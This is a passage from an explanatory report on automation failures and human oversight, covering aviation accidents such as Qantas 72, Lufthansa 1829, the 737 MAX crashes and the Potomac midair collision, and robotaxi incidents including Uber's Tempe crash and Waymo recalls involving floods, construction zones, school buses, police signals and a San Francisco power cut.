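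The crew had detected a sensor fault but not the hazard, which was how the computers would respond to the false data. They would have had to isolate the faulty unit within two minutes to prevent the first pitch-down. Airline engineers on the ground could read the aircraft's fault messages, but it was nearly half an hour after the first pitch-down when they noticed that the messages all involved that unit, and they still recommended no action. They later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which did not stop the false warnings.

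The crew did limit the damage. The second officer switched on the seat-belt sign and, 16 seconds after the first pitch-down began, told everyone to sit down and fasten their seat belts. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened, so the announcement may have prevented injuries in the second pitch-down, though that one was also less violent. The ATSB attributes the small loss of height partly to the crew's prompt action. The crew landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

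After the Flight 72 accident, Airbus rewrote the algorithm to protect against the hazard and gave crews a new procedure for switching off both parts of a unit that fails in this way. The ATSB's *Safety issue* describes the procedure.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors

A sensor fault is harder to notice when the reading sticks at an ordinary value than when it spikes. On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors stuck at ordinary values on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that had left Bilbao for Munich in the rain with 109 passengers. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure, and the second at 4.6 degrees a minute later.

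With three sensors, the computers can reject one bad reading because the other two match. In this case, two sensors gave matching false readings, so the computers rejected the correct one. The false readings became dangerous as the aircraft climbed. An airliner stalls at a smaller angle of attack as it nears cruising speed in thin air, so the protection system is set to activate at a smaller angle there. Eventually this threshold fell below the frozen readings, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

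Airbus had considered a similar failure when it designed the A330 and A340. The ATSB reports that the company knew two sensors could deviate together and outvote the correct one, but judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable". Cold and water can affect several sensors at once, just as fog can obscure the view of neighbouring cameras.

At 08:03, seven minutes after the first sensor froze, the captain noticed that the bands marking the protection's range on the speed display had grown, a symptom of the fault. The first officer was flying. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet* (2015) gives the captain's experience as more than 16,000 flying hours and the first officer's as nearly 6,500.

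Near the top of the climb, the crew disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft began to descend. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015), found that the crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 feet, but could not end the protection with ordinary sidestick inputs. The crew ended it by switching off two of the three air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law. They landed safely about two hours after the descent (BFU, 2015). SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* records no damage or injuries.

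Despite the captain's early observation, the Lufthansa crew did not detect the hazard in time to prevent the loss of control, but they limited the damage and nobody was hurt. Their A321 lost about 4,000 feet, nearly six times as much as the Qantas aircraft. The Qantas passengers were injured by a sudden acceleration that no pilot could have countered. The Lufthansa descent was steadier and began above 30,000 feet, so a response that took a minute was still in time.

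Frozen sensors can also keep a protection system from acting when it should. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany was on a test flight near Perpignan, France. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, water inside two angle-of-attack sensors froze and stopped their vanes. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check the stall protection, and waited for it to act. It did not prevent a stall because the frozen vanes still gave the angle from cruising flight. The crew had little height left to recover, and all seven people on board died.

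### Three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a large movable surface on the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time. If the pilot countered it with the electric trim switches on the control column, it could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

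Lion Air Flight 043, a 737 MAX, left Bali for Jakarta on 28 October 2018. Mechanics had just fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stall warning began shaking the captain's control column at take-off. The captain compared the instruments, concluded that those on the left were faulty, and handed control to the first officer. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. After the third push, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain then used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. When the captain turned the power back on, the problem returned, so the captain cut the power again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

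This crew detected the hazard in time without knowing that MCAS existed. They recognised its effect on the aircraft, and the remedy for a stabiliser that moves by itself is the same whatever the cause. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit was also free to watch while the other two flew.

The same aircraft took off the next morning as Flight 610 with a different crew. The previous captain had reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude, but not the stall warning or the use of the cut-out switches. Mechanics had not found the faulty sensor. The new captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times with the electric trim, but neither pilot used the cut-out switches. The captain then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

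The captain of Flight 610 kept countering the danger without removing its cause. Each correction worked, which may have made the problem look manageable. The crew had several minutes and the switches were within reach, so time alone doesn't explain the difference between this flight and the previous one. The previous crew had an extra pilot, and Flight 610's crew lacked the most useful information about that earlier flight. One flight of each kind is too few to show how much each factor mattered.

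Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines about the danger and the cut-out switches. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees. The crew used the switches after the second automatic push, about 35 seconds after the first had begun. The crew that survived had used them after more pushes.

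But by then the stabiliser was far out of position. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum operating speed. At that speed, the force of the air made the stabiliser's hand wheel too hard to turn. It appears from the flight data that the crew restored power so that they could use the electric trim. They made two brief nose-up corrections, but MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

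The Ethiopian crew identified the problem and used the prescribed switches, but this neither prevented the crash nor limited the harm. Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS, while American and French investigators objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's handling of thrust and speed. Both could have contributed. Reducing thrust would have made the manual trim wheel easier to turn, but the crew would have had to think of this while a false stall warning indicated that the aircraft was flying too slowly.

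Boeing had expected pilots to counter unwanted stabiliser movement within a few seconds. American investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced this movement but not the other alerts that a faulty sensor sets off. The tests therefore measured how quickly pilots react to a single clear problem, whereas the pilots in the accidents had to identify that problem among several alarms, some of them false.

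### Washington: no instructions near the ground

A protection system can also miss a hazard because its designers limited the conditions in which it acts. Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects the transponders of nearby aircraft. It issues traffic advisories, which tell the crew to look for another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them what to do, such as climb or descend. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that TCAS gives a descending aircraft no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground.

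The cut-off prevents nuisance alerts, such as when aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger instructions to arriving ones. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce this problem, but nobody has adjusted the cut-off. Keeping aircraft apart near the ground therefore depends more on controllers and pilots.

On the night of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 was landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying along the Potomac. About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller approved the request.

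The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not identified the airliner. It was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark, and at that distance each was only a point of light. Poor radio reception kept the crew from hearing the word "circling", which was a clue that the airliner would turn towards a different runway. Only 5% to 7% of the airport's northbound arrivals in the previous year had used that runway. The instructor probably expected the airliner to stay on the usual approach, to the right of the helicopter, but it was going to cross from the left.

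The controller's computer gave a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. A helicopter pilot pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during that message, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

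The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, when they were about 450 feet up and one nautical mile from the helicopter. They were too low for a resolution advisory. In a presentation to its board, the NTSB (2026) noted that FAA guidance, which the airline had adopted, prohibits pilots from manoeuvring on the basis of a traffic advisory alone. The pilots had to find the helicopter before manoeuvring, while flying a demanding turn towards the runway. The helicopter had few visible lights against the city behind it and barely moved across their view because the two aircraft were on a collision course. The pilots saw it about one second before impact and pulled up hard. All 67 people on both aircraft died.

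Nobody detected the hazard in time or limited the harm. The controller came closest, but relied on the instructor's answer, which would have sounded the same if the instructor had seen the right aircraft. A human safeguard can therefore also fail without any sign that it has failed. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch them on this route, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

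The NTSB blamed the wider system as well as the people in it. Its probable cause includes the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum altitude, and the Army had not made its pilots properly aware of possible altimeter errors.

In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a newer collision-avoidance system with a lower cut-off would have told the airliner's crew how to avoid the helicopter, reducing the risk of a collision by more than 90%. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that a version still in development for helicopters would have cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half, even with the airliner's existing cut-off. Designers must weigh these benefits against the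 risk of false alarms, because an unnecessary climb can create a new conflict at a busy airport. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate a lower cut-off and require it only if it proves safe.

### Which flights investigators study

Investigation reports are most useful for explaining how a failure happened. Recorder data can correct even an honest witness's memory. Sullivan told AIN that he had pulled the stick almost to the stop, but the ATSB describes the recorded input as moderate. Investigators can also rerun an accident with one thing changed, as the NTSB did with the cut-off altitude. These methods can establish that a crew had no effective control for two seconds, but not how often crews succeed.

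When a fault causes no harm, there is often no accident to investigate. Australian law counts an event as an aircraft accident only if somebody dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is destroyed or seriously damaged. The air data unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. That time, false stall warnings continued for about half an hour, but the flight path was unaffected. The ATSB knows of three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, and only one of them made an aircraft pitch down.

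A crew's rescue of an aircraft can easily go unnoticed. The crew of Lion Air Flight 043 saved their aircraft, but the captain's notes left out the action that saved it. The flight became well known because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If mechanics had found the bad sensor overnight, few people outside the airline would probably have heard of the flight.

Accident reports can greatly understate how often crews prevent harm when sensors fail, because investigators study a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Suppose sensors fail dangerously on 1,000 flights and crews prevent harm on 950 of them. If investigators study all 50 accidents but only 10 of the successful flights, crews succeed in 10 of the 60 cases on file, or 17%, although the true rate is 95%. The same files would also make protection systems look less effective than they are, because a flight on which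 one stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft rarely leads to a major investigation.

The bias is only partial, because investigators also study some incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as Lufthansa 1829, and sometimes find earlier harmless cases once they know what to look for. In Washington, they found a record of helicopters and airliners repeatedly passing close to one another, which the authorities had failed to act on. But investigators cannot tell from a near miss whether a pilot saw the other aircraft or was lucky. Estimating how often people catch what automation misses requires records of ordinary flights, including the routine interventions by pilots that nobody investigates.

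## Road incident reports: hazards the vehicle did not recognise

Robotaxis use learned software to identify nearby objects, predict where they will go and plan a path. Further layers check the plan, brake in an emergency or bring the car to a stop. None of these layers is a formal shield with a proof of safety, so their failures do not show that such a proof is wrong. But they share a shield's main limit, since they can act only on what the system represents. If the software predicts that a pedestrian will stand still beside the lane, an emergency brake that uses the same prediction will not act until the pedestrian is in the way.

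The limit also affects requests for help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that the remote assistants at Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, respond to specific requests. They may therefore never hear of a hazard that the car does not recognise. There is no sign that a car asked for help in time in the incidents that follow, although the car did consult a person in some others, including one with a school bus.

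### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
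| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

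The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Two positions a second apart would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane. Without them, the software used a default prediction for each class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It had no default for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

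The emergency layer used the same predictions, so it detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber's engineers allowed, so the software suppressed braking for one second. The engineers had added this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was also meant to give the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also planned a gradual slowdown. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

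Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors and no response from the driver. The factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. It recognised pedestrians separately, so it did not depend on Uber's incorrect classifications.

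The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds to one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view and that the streetlights gave enough light. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which the NTSB considered probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Attention would have greatly improved her chances but not guaranteed her survival, since some drivers on the Volvo test track hit an obstacle they were looking at.

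Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection could have stopped in time, so a three-second response to an alert at that moment would have been just quick enough. The software gave no alert then because it had classified the object as a vehicle outside the car's path.

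Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered the situation. Uber had left this known hazard out of the software and relied on operators to catch it. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that could have revealed operators' phone use.

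The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Before it resumed testing, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

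### One pickup truck, two collisions

A system can detect an object and still predict its motion wrongly. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

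Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. A vehicle at an angle to its lane is usually turning or changing lanes, but one of the trucks stayed at an angle while travelling straight. Both Waymo cars made the same mistake, much as both drones hit the crane in Tolleson.

Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. A driver at the wheel would almost certainly have seen a truck sticking out into the lane. The filing omits how long the truck was in view, but the relative speeds were low, which usually leaves time to react. For example, a car 40 metres behind an obstacle and closing at 4 metres per second has ten seconds before it hits. A fleet supervisor would have had several minutes to direct other cars away from the tow truck, provided they learned of the first collision and understood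 its cause. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days later.

A human supervisor might have helped less with an earlier Waymo problem. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. The software sometimes failed to detect thin objects, and a person could easily overlook a chain across a driveway too. Waymo had fixed the problem before it issued the recall in 2025, but federal law requires manufacturers to report safety defects even after correcting them.

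### Driving into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

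The system detected the water but did not treat it as a reason to stop. Waymo says the defect could cause its cars to slow down but not stop for possibly impassable water on faster roads. Since the car slowed down, there may have been time to stop and ask for advice, but the filing gives no timings and does not mention a request. Nobody was on board. A driver would probably have seen the water, though its depth would have been harder to judge.

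The filing lists only this event, but WPXI also cites a local newspaper's report that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. If Waymo's staff knew about that car, they had 16 days to restrict driving near floods before the second one was swept away.

Waymo introduced such restrictions on the day of the April 20 event, using weather limits and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. The restrictions avoid the need for a last-minute judgment about the water, but they don't improve the car's ability to make one. Early in May, a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

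### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars also drove repeatedly into roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones that were on the road authorities' schedules. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

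Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second problem could happen in any system of layered checks. Suppose the traffic ahead brakes sharply while the lane beyond the cones is empty. If the software represents the traffic as a danger and the closed lane as free space, a layer designed to prevent collisions may steer the car towards the workers.

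In at least one of the May incidents, a passenger noticed the danger. Elliot Slade told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up. The police also recognised the problem, but they were outside the car and had to chase it through the construction zone. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. The incident lasted long enough for a chase, so an attentive driver would probably have had time to slow down. Slade was a passenger, however, and CBS News does not report that he or his fiancée tried to stop the car.

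Under the recall remedy, updated software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, and Waymo has made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one. Slowing down gives a remote person more time to help. But the software or somebody at Waymo still has to detect that the car has entered the zone, so the remedy helps less when the software misses a closure completely.

All 13 spring events happened on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same closure, so the first mistake can serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. The filing does not specify whether the cars on 19 April and 18 May reached the same closures one after another. If they did, an operator who blocked each closure on the map after the first car entered could have prevented up to ten of the 13 events. The operator would have needed only a prompt report and the authority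 to redirect the other cars, and would not have had to react as quickly as a driver.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, after updating most of its cars, but the improvement did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the November recall documents, which list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 events. The filings count only failures, so they do not show what share of closures the cars handled correctly. That share may have been high, since Waymo cars make more than half a million trips a week, mostly on ordinary streets.

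Phil Koopman, a researcher in automated vehicle safety, had criticised Waymo's approach after the spring recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He pointed out that the seven events in May had followed restrictions and operational changes introduced in April. The autumn events strengthen this criticism, because they followed a software remedy as well.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". One reason was that three cars had driven into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. The DMV will review evidence that the cars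 can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The ban is a human override of the whole fleet. It came too late to prevent the first incidents, but it can prevent more of them even if nobody can recognise each closure in time. Waymo went further and suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

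### Police instructions

The DMV's decision also followed an incident on 6 November, when California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, patrol cars form a barrier that other vehicles must not pass. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes video of a Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer then swerved into the gap, and the Waymo car stayed behind with the other traffic.

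The car did not hit the patrol cars, so its software evidently represented them as obstacles, but it apparently lacked the rule the officers were enforcing. The officers and the drivers waiting behind them understood that rule. The car was moving slowly enough for the officers to close the gap before it got through, though the video does not show how many seconds they had.

The officers detected the problem and acted in time, but they were not part of Waymo's safety system. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* notes that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, and that it was unclear whether anyone was in the car. The officers had no way to command the car, so they blocked it with their own vehicles. This worked at low speed, but it would be much more dangerous at normal freeway speed.

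The second November recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo car correctly stopped when an officer signalled it to, but did not keep following the instruction after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

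The system had represented the instruction, but apparently not that it still applied when the officer was out of sight. The Uber car similarly lost the pedestrian's earlier positions. In both cases, the software needed to combine current observations with earlier ones. A drone would face the same difficulty with the imagined firefighter's gesture, because it has to retain the prohibition when smoke hides the firefighter.

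A human driver in the Waymo car would probably have kept waiting, because people know that an officer doesn't disappear when a vehicle passes in front. Waiting was the safe action and would not have required fast reactions. A supervisor would have had less time, because the car had already obeyed the signal and appeared to be handling the junction correctly. They would have had to notice it setting off without permission, then brake before it reached the other vehicle's path. At 8 mph, a car covers 10 metres in less than three seconds.

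That speed comes from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report Waymo submitted to NHTSA in May. The report probably describes the same crash, which it places at a junction in Austin. Nobody was driving the Waymo car, and the report lists no injuries. The other driver had entered the junction at an officer's direction. The report mentions the officers but not the signal to the Waymo car or the car's blocked view. It states only that the car stopped and then proceeded after the cross traffic cleared. Anyone relying on it could easily have classified the crash as an ordinary failure to yield and missed that the car had lost track of an instruction.

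On 6 November, Waymo finished updating its cars to fix the hand-signal problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The same day, one of its cars tried to pass the traffic break. The update covered manual commands at intersections, but the officers on the freeway gave their instruction by how they positioned their cars.

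## Records of vehicles that stop and ask a person

Remote assistance requires less human vigilance than supervision does, because the car prompts the adviser when its software is uncertain what to do. Remote assistance can't help when the software registers no uncertainty, but it should suit hazards that the software detects without fully interpreting them.

### Seventy advisers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents wait in a pool until the software assigns them a request, which they deal with in seconds before returning to the pool.

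The same month, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's letter, its cars likewise keep driving themselves while they wait, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. They can also reject advice. In a video that Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

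Waymo's agents do tasks such as checking whether a car is clean and suggesting a path around an obstacle, but they cannot steer. Their closest tool to steering is for cars stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt such a car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Nobody had used the tool outside training when Waymo wrote to the senator.

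Tesla allows its operators to do more. According to its letter, they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. The operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, but the letter doesn't include figures for staff or vehicles.

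Connection delays matter more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. These delays matter little to a stationary car waiting several seconds for an answer.

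### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

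The car then asked a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The car was already doing the right thing, so the agent's answer was a false override. The agent never touched the controls, but the answer had the same effect as an order to go. The NTSB has published only a preliminary account and has not determined the cause, so the car might conceivably have set off without the answer. A human driver would not necessarily have done better, since five other drivers passed the same bus.

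All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. One reason is that a factual answer is harder for a car to check than a suggested path. The car can compare a path with what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist, but it asks a factual question only when its own evidence seems insufficient. If it gives the agent's answer more weight than its camera data, a wrong answer removes what was keeping it stopped.

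The senator's office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus was still showing its signals after the answer arrived. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not tell which the agent meant.

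Designers could require a second agent to confirm any answer that allows the car to move, since a mistaken "no" can send it past children, which is worse than the short delay from a mistaken "yes." The second agent would add limited protection, because both agents would see the same video and read the same confusing question.

### A recall that covered only the software

Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected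 vehicles on 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The wrong answer in Austin came eight weeks after that update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query to check whether the remedy had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. It also reports that Waymo says it has improved their behaviour and received no citations since March.

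Neither the regulator nor Waymo has said how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. The recall remedy stopped cars from putting the obstruction rule ahead of the school bus rule, but it could not stop an agent from telling a car that there was no bus to wait for. If agents' wrong answers caused several of the later incidents, Waymo would also need to change its questions, its training or how its cars use the answers.

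### A thousand cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars coped well at first, but that requests for help increased as the power cut continued into the evening. The agents answering these requests could not keep up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

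Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so many cars probably stopped more than once.

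The stopped cars endangered people who had nothing to do with them. The transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) records that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

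An invented example shows how a queue like this can form. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 remote agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 40 questions a minute. On a normal evening, each car asks one question an hour, so the agents get about 17 questions a minute. They are busy 42% of the time, and cars rarely have to queue.

During a power cut, each car asks a question after every 15 minutes of driving, on average. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would ask 67 questions a minute, which is more than the agents can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the others ask only 40 questions a minute:

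cars driving = 40 questions per minute × 15 minutes = 600

cars standing still = 1,000 − 600 = 400

time each car stands still = 400 ÷ 40 per minute = 10 minutes

The cars ask questions four times as often as usual, but the typical stop lasts 20 times as long. If dark junctions are harder to judge and each answer takes a minute, 700 cars stand still for 35 minutes each. Doubling the original staff or halving the number of questions would remove most of the waiting.

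Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It now sends them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems reasonable, because the cars already had a rule for dark signals and were asking people to confirm it. The city's summary of the hearing also mentions a system for ranking problems by urgency. Without one, a car that encounters something unusual may have to wait behind hundreds of others asking about traffic lights.

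Another option is to take cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its own letter to the senator that it monitors how busy its advisers are and can make fewer cars available, bring in more advisers or transfer work to another centre. Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, but by then many cars were stuck.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car's question may have been sensible by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could stay stuck after getting its answer if questions were answered in the wrong order. Smith also suggests that the cars may have rejected the advice they got, though Waymo blames the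 backlog.

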